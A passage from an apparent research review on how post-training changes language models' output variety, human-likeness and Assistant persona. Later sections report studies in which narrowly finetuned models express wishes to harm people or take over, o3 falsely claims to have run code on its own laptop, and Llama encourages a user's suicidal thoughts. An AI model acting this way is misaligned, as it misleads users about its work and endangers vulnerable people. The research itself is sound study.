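Mozo Quesada and colleagues attribute most of the lost variety to preference fine-tuning and report that SFT preserves variety. They cite Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) for this. Liu had models answer each of 200 factual questions repeatedly and counted the questions on which all the answers were nearly the same. Zephyr's base model had no such questions, the model after SFT had three, and the model after DPO had eight.

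Liu's conclusion that DPO is the cause rests on a difference of five questions. In a second family, Tülu 3, the counts were zero, zero and one. The effect was much larger in Qwen3-14B, where the count rose from two questions for the base model to 57 for the tuned one, but Liu didn't separate the stages there. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities is better evidence. It fell from 1.175 nats at the base stage to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so about 70% of the drop came at DPO.

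Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found the opposite for one of the models they tested. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks with 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version, which reasons before it answers, lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and only another 4% at DPO. The "Instruct" version, which answers directly, was 38% below the base model after SFT and lost another 23% at DPO.

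The table puts these results next to the others. All changes are percentages of the base model's value.

| Measure | Study | Change at SFT | Further change at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of meaning, Olmo 3 Think | Karouzos and colleagues | −62% | −4% |
| Variety of meaning, Olmo 3 Instruct | Karouzos and colleagues | −38% | −23% |
| Loss of an outside reader, OLMo-2 | Nik Khah and Bahreini | −9% | +2% |
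| Loss of an outside reader, Zephyr | Nik Khah and Bahreini | −25% | +1% |
| Unevenness of topic jumps, OLMo 32B | Li and colleagues | −8% | −8% |
| Variety of style after the same opening, OLMo 32B | Li and colleagues | −17% | −40% to −46% |
| Entropy of next-token probabilities | Liu | −10% | −24% |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Two of them include Zephyr, and SFT looks responsible in one and DPO in the other. Suppose a base model sometimes answers the question about 2006 like a quiz page and sometimes like a forum post. SFT might teach it to always reply in a polite full sentence, though in many wordings, and DPO might then make it settle on one wording. An outside reader would mainly notice the first change, because polite full sentences are easy to predict, while counting repeated answers would mainly reveal the second.

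Karouzos and colleagues measured the two Olmo 3 models in the same way, so the choice of measure can't explain why the models differ. The researchers suggest that the training examples do. SFT moves a model toward its example answers, so it should make the model's output less varied only if those answers lack variety. The Think model's examples were about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by just two other AI models, while the Instruct model's examples came from a wider range of sources.

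The Instruct model also supports this explanation. Its developers started from the Think model after SFT and gave it a second round of SFT on the broader examples. On a typical task, this recovered about 40% of the variety that the first round had removed, so SFT can increase variety as well as reduce it. Karouzos and colleagues claim only that variety changes along with the data, because the two sets of examples also differed in other ways. For instance, the second set left out the written reasoning.

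Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to be why the Think model's answers are less varied. When the researchers made it answer without reasoning, it made more mistakes, but on almost every task its answers were no more varied.

DPO removes more variety from models that have more left. It removed little from the Think model and much more from the Instruct model, leaving them with 38% and 34% of the base model's variety, respectively. In Jang and colleagues' test with stated probabilities, SFT and DPO each added about the same amount of error to OLMo-2, a result between these two cases.

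Preference fine-tuning could still be responsible for a large drop at SFT, because the models that wrote the example answers had already been through post-training. If preference fine-tuning had narrowed their style, the new model would learn that narrow style by imitation, and a stage-by-stage comparison would attribute it to SFT. None of these studies rules this out. Repeating SFT with the same prompts but with answers written by many different people would test it.

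Reinforcement learning also has no fixed effect. Olmo 3 versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety. However, they were much less capable, solving between 50% and 61% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for the Think model.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers alone, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. This check isn't possible for fiction. There, the variety of meaning fell by about 63%, while an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

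Word counts can miss this kind of narrowing. The Think model's stories used a much greater variety of words and phrases than the base model's (0.80 compared with 0.23), but their meanings were far more alike. A reader might find the vocabulary of a single story rich and notice the sameness only after reading several.

### Where tuned models come closer to human text

Variety in a base model's writing isn't always human variety. In the study by Li and colleagues, a program also labeled the main emotion of each sentence in the *New Yorker* continuations:

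| Share of sentences | Human | Base | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model's writing was melodramatic, and the final model's was too calm. From the base model to the final model, the gap from the human share of sentences shrank from 27 percentage points to 12.5 for conflict and from 12 to 8 for surprise or curiosity, and it stayed at 16 for neutral sentences. Li and colleagues write that the final model ended up further from people than the base model on all of these emotions, which their own figures contradict.

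The other model families tested show this more clearly. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up about 41% of the human sentences. Their share fell from 68% in the base version to 39% in the tuned version for Qwen2.5-32B, from 68% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 55% to 33% for Gemma 3 12B. All three tuned models were closer to the human figure than their base versions were, and tuned Qwen was about two points away from it.

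The evidence from dialogue is mixed. People in conversation tend to reuse each other's grammar. For example, someone who has just heard "I gave you the book" is more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) measured this reuse in 707 everyday conversations, with one speaker's lines replaced by output from 16 Llama and Gemma models. At first sight, the base models reused grammar about as much as people did, and every tuned model reused it more.

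But the tuned models' replies overlapped more because they contained more grammatical constructions, and so had more chances to repeat one. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of constructions, the odds that a tuned model would reuse a given construction were about 0.6 times those of a base model.

Base models can also fail in ways that no writer would. In the 2024 comparison, a single continuation by the smaller Llama base model repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times. Milička and colleagues couldn't find a base model that worked properly in Czech. Llama 3.1, the best in English, didn't produce usable text. Claude 3 Opus, a tuned model, came closest to human Czech, but its style was still about as far from human writing as that of the worst models in English.

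Further training can also bring a tuned model closer to human writing. When Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on real social media replies, the instruction-tuned models generally improved the most, and the gap between them and the base models narrowed. Several base models became easier to detect after the same training.

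## Whether trained assistants behave like people and pass for them

Researchers can test whether a model behaves like a person, as well as writes like one, by comparing its responses with those of people in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in a dataset called Psych-201. The experiments include gambling games, moral dilemmas, memory tests and a task in which participants decide whether a string of letters, such as "seaplane", is a word.

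A model reads the transcript of a session up to a participant's response, then predicts that response. Its score is the pretraining loss, computed only on the participants' responses. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, had an average loss of 1.557 nats, which is what a model would get by giving every response a probability of 21%. High probabilities are hard to reach because some tasks have many possible responses and people are hard to predict.

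Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. The post-trained version had the higher loss in almost every comparison. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual values. The average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added training on images.

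These effects are very small, since psychologists usually call even a d of 0.2 small. If the losses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means that a random loss from the tuned model is higher than a random one from the base model 53% of the time. If the losses in an experiment had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the tuned model's loss would be 0.055 nats higher on average. Where the base model gave a response a probability of 50%, the tuned model would then typically give it about 47%.

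Even if one model nearly always predicts responses slightly better than another, d can be small because some responses are hard for any model to predict, which increases the standard deviation. Post-training seems to make models slightly but reliably worse at predicting people. If it made them more human-like in this sense, their losses should have fallen. But the comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

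The prompt format doesn't seem to be the reason. In the main comparison, the tuned models read plain transcripts without the special markers that normally separate a user's messages from an assistant's. Adding the markers made their predictions worse.

### Is it only overconfidence?

Post-training narrows a model's outputs, which makes it bad at predicting people whose choices vary. Suppose people press the E key 70% of the time in a task. A model that gives E a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 nats. If tuning raised this probability to 95%, the loss would rise to 0.93 nats, even though the model would still correctly predict which key people press most often.

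Binz and colleagues therefore also counted how often each model's most probable response was the one the participant gave. In the example, both models would be right 70% of the time. But in the real experiments with a fixed set of choices, the tuned models were right less often than the base models. Post-training had changed which response they ranked first, so overconfidence can't be the only cause, though it could still be a large part of it. Fitting a separate temperature for each model before scoring it would help show how large a part, because temperature changes a model's confidence without changing its rankings.

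The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's shortcuts and biases from human text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, a reasoning model would match people poorly on "seaplane" because it recognizes words better than they do.

### Newer models and descriptions of the participant

The gap has grown in newer versions of Qwen. For instruction-tuned models, d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the tuned models may be improving too, but more slowly. Developers now put more computing power into post-training, which could explain the trend, but the trend comes from a single family of models.

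Researchers who use chatbots in place of human participants often describe a person in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person. Binz and colleagues tested this by putting a short interview before each transcript, with details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The interviews made almost no difference (d between −0.02 and 0.02) and didn't help even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter.

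One possible reason is that a transcript already reveals a lot about the participant. After 50 rounds of a gambling game, it shows how cautious the player is, and the player's age may add little. The result therefore doesn't show that descriptions are useless when a model has no other information about a person. It fits Pagan and colleagues' finding that a social media user's real replies made a model's imitation more human, while a description of the user didn't.

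Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on transcripts from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. On tasks new to it, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, with a d of 0.28. The standard error is 0.10, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger, but it is probably positive. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more like people if the examples show what people did. Skobelev and colleagues found the same when they trained models on survey answers.

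### When human feedback seemed to help

An earlier study, *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024), compared the original GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version and one trained with RLHF. The tasks tested subject-verb agreement, judgments of whether sentences were acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The RLHF version's answers, including its mistakes, were the most like people's. It also tended to be uncertain where people disagreed.

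This was published as a one-paragraph conference abstract without any figures, so we can't tell how large the effect was or how it compares with a d of 0.11. Both results may be right, because the studies differ in several ways.

The original GPT-3, from 2020, was bad at following instructions. If asked whether a sentence was acceptable, it might have continued with another question. Training it to answer at all would make its responses look more human. Current base models benefit less from this training, especially if their midtraining already included instruction data. Transcripts like those in Psych-201 also include the participant's earlier responses, which show a base model what kind of response comes next.

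Whether a model becomes more like people as it improves also depends on the task. People are good at judging whether a sentence in their own language is acceptable, so improving at that task brings a model closer to them. In many of the experiments in Psych-201, people make systematic errors, so a model that performs better behaves less like them. Even so, Binz and colleagues found the gap in every area they tested, and it was especially wide for language, where Contreras Kallens and colleagues had found an improvement.

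### Reading times

Reading speed can be used to test a model without asking it any questions. People slow down at words they don't expect. The corresponding measure of how unexpected a word is for a model is surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the word. Researchers check how much surprisal helps predict the time people spend on each word, after accounting for the word's length and frequency.

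Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested 26 models on two collections of reading times. They also tried measures of how uncertain the model was before it saw the word. Their summary is that instruction-tuned models often do worse than base models, but the details are mixed. Tuned models fit the reading times better in 15 of 34 comparisons and worse in 19:

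| Tuned models | Better than base | Worse than base |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 9 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | 6 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 4 |

Falcon's tuning used SFT without RLHF, and Llama 2's included RLHF, so Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect that RLHF causes the worse results. But one of the two GPT-3.5 models was tuned with SFT alone, and it also did worse than the GPT-3 base model in both of its comparisons. The GPT-3.5 models are closely related to the ones that Contreras Kallens and colleagues tested, so whether post-training makes a model more human-like seems to depend partly on the task.

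Reading times also complicate the idea that pretraining makes models human-like. Among the base models, the smallest fit the reading times best, and those best at predicting text fit them worst. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) reports that the fit peaks after about two billion training tokens and then declines. Developers now train models on thousands of times as many tokens. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that as models get better at predicting the next word, adding simple counts of words and word pairs improves their predictions of reading time more.

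Among base models, those that are worse at predicting ordinary text fit people better. Instruction tuning made the Llama 2 and Falcon models worse at predicting ordinary text, but in 32 of the 34 cases, the tuned model fit people worse than that trend would suggest.

Newer base models do better on Psych-201 while larger ones do worse on reading times because the two tests use a model differently. In Psych-201, the model predicts what somebody else will do, so more knowledge helps. In a reading test, the model's probabilities stand in for the reader's expectations. If a rare surname appears thousands of times in the training data, the model will give it a fairly high probability, but the reader will still stumble over it.

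Fine-tuning can also improve this kind of likeness. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) is about sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". Ordinary models didn't correctly predict which kinds of misleading sentence slow people down the most. After fine-tuning on human reading times, they did, even for sentences they hadn't seen in training. They also got better at predicting how people read ordinary text, and lost only a little general language ability.

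### What comes to mind

Some differences between models and people probably have little to do with post-training. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, a task people had done for an earlier study. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings and inner states less often.

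The researchers then checked whether people and models used the same kinds of answer for the same words. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, and GPT-5.4's was 0.30. The researchers estimated that the correlation between two groups of people would be 0.97. Larger models were no more human-like than smaller ones, and models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

The models did much better when asked to rate words on qualities such as how closely they relate to emotion, coming within about 0.1 of the human level. They could recognize which words relate to feelings but didn't bring up feelings where people would. Similarly, GPT-4o could describe a 70–30 split but still answered A every time. Chlapanis and colleagues report that instruction tuning doesn't account for the gap.

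### Playing the user in a conversation

Companies often test chatbots on simulated users, which are usually other chatbots told to act like people. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue that base models simulate people better. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on Reddit threads, people's chats with AI models, and conversations in which people plan trips or make bookings. Each model read part of a conversation and wrote eight versions of the person's next message.

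The researchers compared the models' messages with the real ones using MAUVE, a measure of how well two collections of text cover the same range of meanings. A score of 1 means the measure detects no difference between them. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the tuned models scored substantially lower. The base models also predicted the real messages about as well as their own, whereas the tuned models predicted their own very well and the real ones much less well.

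A good classifier might still tell the messages from human writing despite a MAUVE score near 1. MAUVE sorts texts into broad groups and compares their sizes, so it can miss small differences in wording. Pagan and colleagues trained a classifier that could detect most social media replies from base models.

One travel-planning conversation shows the difference. The person had a private list of ten wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID. The travel assistant first asked how the person was doing, and the person replied, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." The base model wrote, "I am doing great. Thanks." The tuned model wrote that it was good and was in town for the day, and asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

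Human users mentioned an average of 0.9 wishes per message. Base models mentioned 0.9 to 1.2, and tuned models mentioned 2.8 to 6.6, often in the exact wording of the list. Tuned models apparently treat the list as instructions to carry out. An assistant should do that with a list from its user, but it makes the models unrealistic as customers.

This comparison also confounds tuning with prompting, because only the tuned models were instructed to play the user. The results weren't uniform, either. The researchers labeled each turn by its purpose, such as making a request or giving information. Tuned Qwen2.5-14B matched the human mix of purposes better than its base model did, but the two were about equal at matching sequences of two or three turns.

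Base models sometimes wander off topic or lose track of what the person wanted, so Kang and colleagues had a base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model choose one without editing it. This combination kept almost all of the base model's variety and matched the order of people's requests and replies better than either model did alone. The tuned model could help choose a suitable humanlike message even though it seldom wrote one.

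### Turing tests with and without a persona

To pass a Turing test, a model only has to convince a judge that it is human, and its choices aren't compared with those of a particular person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge chat with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, who took turns as the judge and as the human in the test.

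Some of the models received a prompt describing a persona: a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others were told only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. This is how often judges picked the machine as the human:

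| Machine | Persona prompt | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69.2% | 75.5% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 27.7% | 42.1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | No | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21% |
| ELIZA | – | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23% |

Without a persona, judges picked the human over GPT-4.5 about two times in three, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Some judges thought ELIZA was the human because it didn't act like an AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA was a poor imitation of a person, but it didn't sound like a modern assistant. So people can spot chatbots partly because they have learned how chatbots talk.

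The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the model, so after post-training the model could still write like a casual young person but didn't do so by default. The plain prompt had also told the model to seem human, so trying to be a helpful assistant doesn't fully explain its lower success rate with that prompt. In UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human-like but are less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so.

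The experiment doesn't show that post-training created the default style, because it included no base models. A base model without a persona might do badly too, since it could continue the chat in almost anyone's voice. The 73% figure is also close to a best case. Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models, while the people in the test had no coaching. They suggest that people might have done just as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

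The researchers ran a longer version of the test, with 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Judges picked GPT-5 with the persona prompt over the real person 59% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B with the same prompt 56% of the time. More time therefore didn't help judges spot the machines, though the researchers didn't test either model without a persona in this version.

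### How a machine can seem more human than a person

A machine can be judged human more often than a real person is. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and AI models behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. The judges mostly made small talk and paid attention to style, and only about 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges who chose a partner as the human because that partner didn't know something were usually right.

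Kang and colleagues aren't convinced that such a model has passed, because judges who pick the machine as the human 73% of the time are telling the two apart quite well but mislabeling them. A model can win by always writing messages that judges find most human, whereas real people vary and some seem odd. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so a person who seems especially human could beat most other people too.

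GPT-4.5 can pass for a person in one short chat. But a thousand copies with the same persona prompt would probably be easy to recognize as a group, because they would all write like introverts who use slang, while a thousand people would vary more.

Even single conversations contain clues that people miss. Hasan and colleagues took 557 of the longer games from Jones and Bergen's earlier release, in which the judges were right only 54.6% of the time. They had GPT-5 rate each conversation on 32 traits and trained a simple classifier on the ratings. The classifier correctly identified the human side 77% of the time. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 compared pairs of dialogues, one with a human partner and one with an AI, and picked the human one 78% and 76% of the time, respectively.

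A model that passes for a person in text may not pass in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listened to spoken dialogues and judged whether the responder was a person or a machine. They were right 73% of the time overall and 84% of the time when the responder was a machine.

### Training a model to pass

If their default style reveals that models are machines, developers could train them to use a different one. Hasan and colleagues did this with HAL, which uses DPO to reward the traits that distinguish people from machines. They reduced the 32 traits to 16, with almost no loss of accuracy, and combined them into one score that gave the most weight to brief, casual replies.

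They then had eight AI models write conversations as patients visiting a doctor. Whenever two conversations for the same patient had clearly different scores, they used the higher-scoring one as the preferred answer. This gave 7,175 pairs, which they used to train seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Scores rose for all seven, and larger models didn't gain more than smaller ones.

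The study tested whether people noticed by having 69 participants play the doctor and chat with two models side by side. Qwen2.5-14B had a win rate of 61.8% after HAL training, compared with 53.6% without it and 34.3% for GPT-4o mini. With only about 200 comparisons per model, the eight-point difference between the two versions of Qwen could be due to chance. No real patients took part, so the test compared how human the models seemed but didn't show whether any could pass for a person.

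The participants' reasons suggest that the method targets the right traits. Of the 55 who explained their choices, 22 mentioned short replies, and 17 said overly polite or formal replies put them off. Shorter replies were also the largest change in Qwen's behavior after training. But its conversations became more alike on several traits, so even training a model to seem human can reduce how much its conversations vary.

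AI models wrote all the conversations in the training pairs. Human transcripts determined which traits to reward, and the preferred answers were the most human-sounding ones the models had written. DPO made that way of speaking more common, much as the persona prompt had done for GPT-4.5 without any training.

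## Why assistants speak of themselves as if they were human

A short persona prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 pass for a young person who uses slang, so a finished model can still write as many different characters. Marks and colleagues argue that the assistant people normally talk to is also a character. In their persona selection model, published in February 2026, pretraining teaches a language model to write as all sorts of people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Many of the characters in the training text are human, so the Assistant sometimes talks as if it were human too.

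### The Assistant as a character

Predicting a story well often requires keeping track of what the characters want and know. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, but doesn't know that he wants it himself. In the model's completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only because he wants the job and she doesn't know it.

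The same ability can produce a rough assistant without any post-training. If a document contains fourteen conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully, followed by a new question, the most likely continuation is another helpful answer. On this view, post-training makes the helpful character the default and fills in its personality, but the model is still writing what a character would say.

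Marks and colleagues credit the idea to Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who in 2022 both described language models as learning to represent the agents behind a text. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues proposed role play as a way to understand chatbots, and in 2025 the blogger nostalgebraist wrote about the Assistant as a character.

Marks and colleagues separate the network from the Assistant, much as one would separate a novelist from a character. They consider it reasonable to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and preferences, as readers discuss a character's, without attributing any to the network.

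### Do developers train the human manner in directly?

A simpler explanation is that assistants sound like people because developers train them to. Developers want this, at least in part. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company is aiming for, compares Claude to a person who has good values and is extremely good at their job. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic says it builds these values directly into Claude's training.

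The two explanations make different predictions. If the human manner comes only from direct training, it should appear mainly where it pleases raters or matches the example answers. Training a model to do one odd thing also shouldn't change its behavior elsewhere, and descriptions of AI in the pretraining text should have little effect after thorough post-training.

The persona selection model predicts human-like behavior no developer wanted, because a character comes with traits nobody chose. It also predicts that training on one behavior can change many others, and that stories about AI in the pretraining text will affect the finished assistant. Both explanations could be partly right, since Marks and colleagues accept that post-training refines the character.

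### Ancestors, blazers and panic

Claude's phrase "our ancestors" is common in writing about evolution, and a person writing an example answer might well use it too, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

The blazer is better evidence, because nobody at Anthropic wanted a shopkeeper that claimed to wear one. The claim also fit with others, such as its promise to deliver orders in person, so the model was keeping up a character rather than repeating a stray phrase. However, its instructions had given it a job that people usually do. Marks and colleagues describe a similar case from Chowdhury and colleagues (2025). OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and explained a wrong number by saying it had miscopied it from the screen.

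Displays of emotion are harder to explain as trained behavior when they make a model less useful. While playing Pokémon, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking, and its reasoning tended to be worse when it did. Gemini models have also expressed extreme distress over difficult coding tasks. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage it to express distress of its own. But Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and empathetic, and a model that learned to express sympathy might also start expressing distress.

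Developers could test the persona selection model by training an assistant to deny having any feelings. According to Marks and colleagues, the language model might learn to write a character that has feelings and hides them, which could make the assistant less honest in other ways. If the assistant's emotional language is just a trained habit, the training should stop it and have few other effects.

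Some of the characters are AIs. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued "making paperclips". An AI that wants only to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The opening words already gave the character a secret goal, so the answer isn't evidence that Claude has one, but it does suggest that the model used familiar stories about AI to complete the sentence.

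The training data for newer base models also includes many conversations with older chatbots. When a current assistant outputs "I'm frustrated," it may be imitating an earlier assistant rather than a person, and we can't tell which from the wording alone.

### Narrow training that changes the whole character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with security holes in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. In a related experiment, a model trained to use outdated bird names stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

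The persona selection model explains why these behaviors go together, which direct training doesn't. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's code is more likely than most to wish them harm, and someone who uses 19th-century bird names probably lives in the 19th century.

The strictest version of the model treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating about who the Assistant is. Suppose a base model could continue a programming conversation as one of three characters, who write insecure code at different rates when nobody has asked for it:

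| Character | Chance of writing insecure code | Share before training | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful engineer | 1% | 95% | 37% | 1% |
| Careless engineer | 20% | 4% | 31% | 20% |
| Saboteur | 80% | 1% | 31% | 79% |

Two examples are enough to make the saboteur the most likely character, and a saboteur would behave badly in other conversations too. If the user had asked for insecure code, as a teacher might, all three characters would probably have written it, and their shares would hardly change. Experiments support this, since models trained on the same code with such a request in the prompt don't become broadly malicious. Developers call this technique inoculation prompting.

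Real training doesn't update models so neatly, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version too strong. Another, simpler explanation for the inoculation result is that the model learned to write insecure code only on request. But this doesn't explain the original experiment, where the bad behavior spread far beyond code.

A model can also learn how a character behaves from descriptions alone. Berglund and colleagues trained one on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to reply as Pangolin, it replied in German, although the training included no demonstrations of this.

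### Persona vectors

If the Assistant is built from characters in human text, the network should represent its traits much as it represents theirs. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found a sign of this in versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious after narrow training. The internal feature that most strongly controlled this behavior was also active on quotes from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents.

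A more general method uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As a network processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To find the vector for "evil", researchers have a model write some answers as an evil character and others as a harmless one. A second model checks that the answers are coherent and in character. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

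v = average(evil answers) − average(harmless answers)

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes makes its answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less evil. Researchers call this steering.

Chen and colleagues developed the method on instruction-tuned models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to base models to see when the vectors first appear. The researchers tested four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 versions of Olmo 3 7B from different points in pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them a description of a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's wallet.

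Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The "evil" vector reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the "humorous" vector had barely emerged by the end. The earliest vectors still worked on the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

This is good evidence that the Assistant shares representations with other characters. The researchers extracted the vectors from text about a fictional person called Alex, yet they changed how the Assistant answered in its chat format. But an "impolite" vector might make any speaker's text ruder. The experiment doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on these vectors to produce the Assistant's behavior.

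Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions with vectors from the base model. SFT weakened only the effect of "impolite", which makes sense because example answers are usually polite. The effects of "evil" and "sycophantic" fell only after DPO, and RLVR made little further difference. They conclude that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". That is a lot to conclude from four traits that are all common in human writing and don't include being an AI assistant.

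*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion. Simple classifiers that read a network's activations detected emotion as well in base models as in instruction-tuned ones. Post-training therefore didn't create the ability to represent emotion, although it did rearrange the representations. Representing emotion is different from claiming to have it, but a model would need to represent emotion to make that claim convincingly.

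### The Assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the Assistant persona in the activations of three instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, including consultant, teenager, ghost and whale, and answered 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and calculated the main ways in which these averages differed.

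In all three models, the roles differed most along a dimension running from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional roles like consultant, reviewer and analyst. The models' default voice, the Assistant, was only 0.03 from the professional end, on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On each of the next nine dimensions, it was at least 0.27 from either end. The researchers then defined the Assistant axis as the average activation in the default voice minus the average across all the roles.

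They compared base and tuned models in two ways. First, they had Gemma's base model process role-play answers the tuned version had written, and found nearly the same main dimensions in both models. Because the base model only read these answers, the result shows that it distinguishes the characters, but not that it would write them in the same way.

For the second comparison, the researchers took the axis from tuned versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and generated 400 continuations at each steering strength. With steering toward the Assistant, more continuations described therapists and consultants, and fewer described people with a religious purpose. Continuations of "I would describe myself as" contained more words like "friendly" and "helpful".

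Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters that the base model already had, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. It isn't surprising that the continuations were about people, since a speaker who says "my job is to" in a document is rarely a machine. The shift from spiritual people to professional ones is more informative than the fact that the continuations were about people.

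Steering the tuned models away from the Assistant made them more likely to claim a human life. When the researchers gave Qwen the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that a lab at Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, the steered Qwen claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience. Gemma rarely claimed to be human and more often took on machine-like identities, while Llama took on human and machine-like identities about equally. Steering Llama and Gemma further made their writing mystical and theatrical.

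Post-training seems to partly suppress human self-description. A base model readily continues "I would describe myself as" in the voice of a person, but the Assistant normally doesn't. An assistant that claims to have a blazer may be repeating a pattern from pretraining that post-training didn't fully remove.

Lu and colleagues also had other AI models play the users in hundreds of ordinary conversations. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it when a user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama told a distressed user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", and later encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

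To prevent this, the researchers raised the models' activations along the axis whenever they fell below a set minimum. This made the models' answers in such conversations more measured. It also cut harmful answers to prompts that used role play to get around safety training by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

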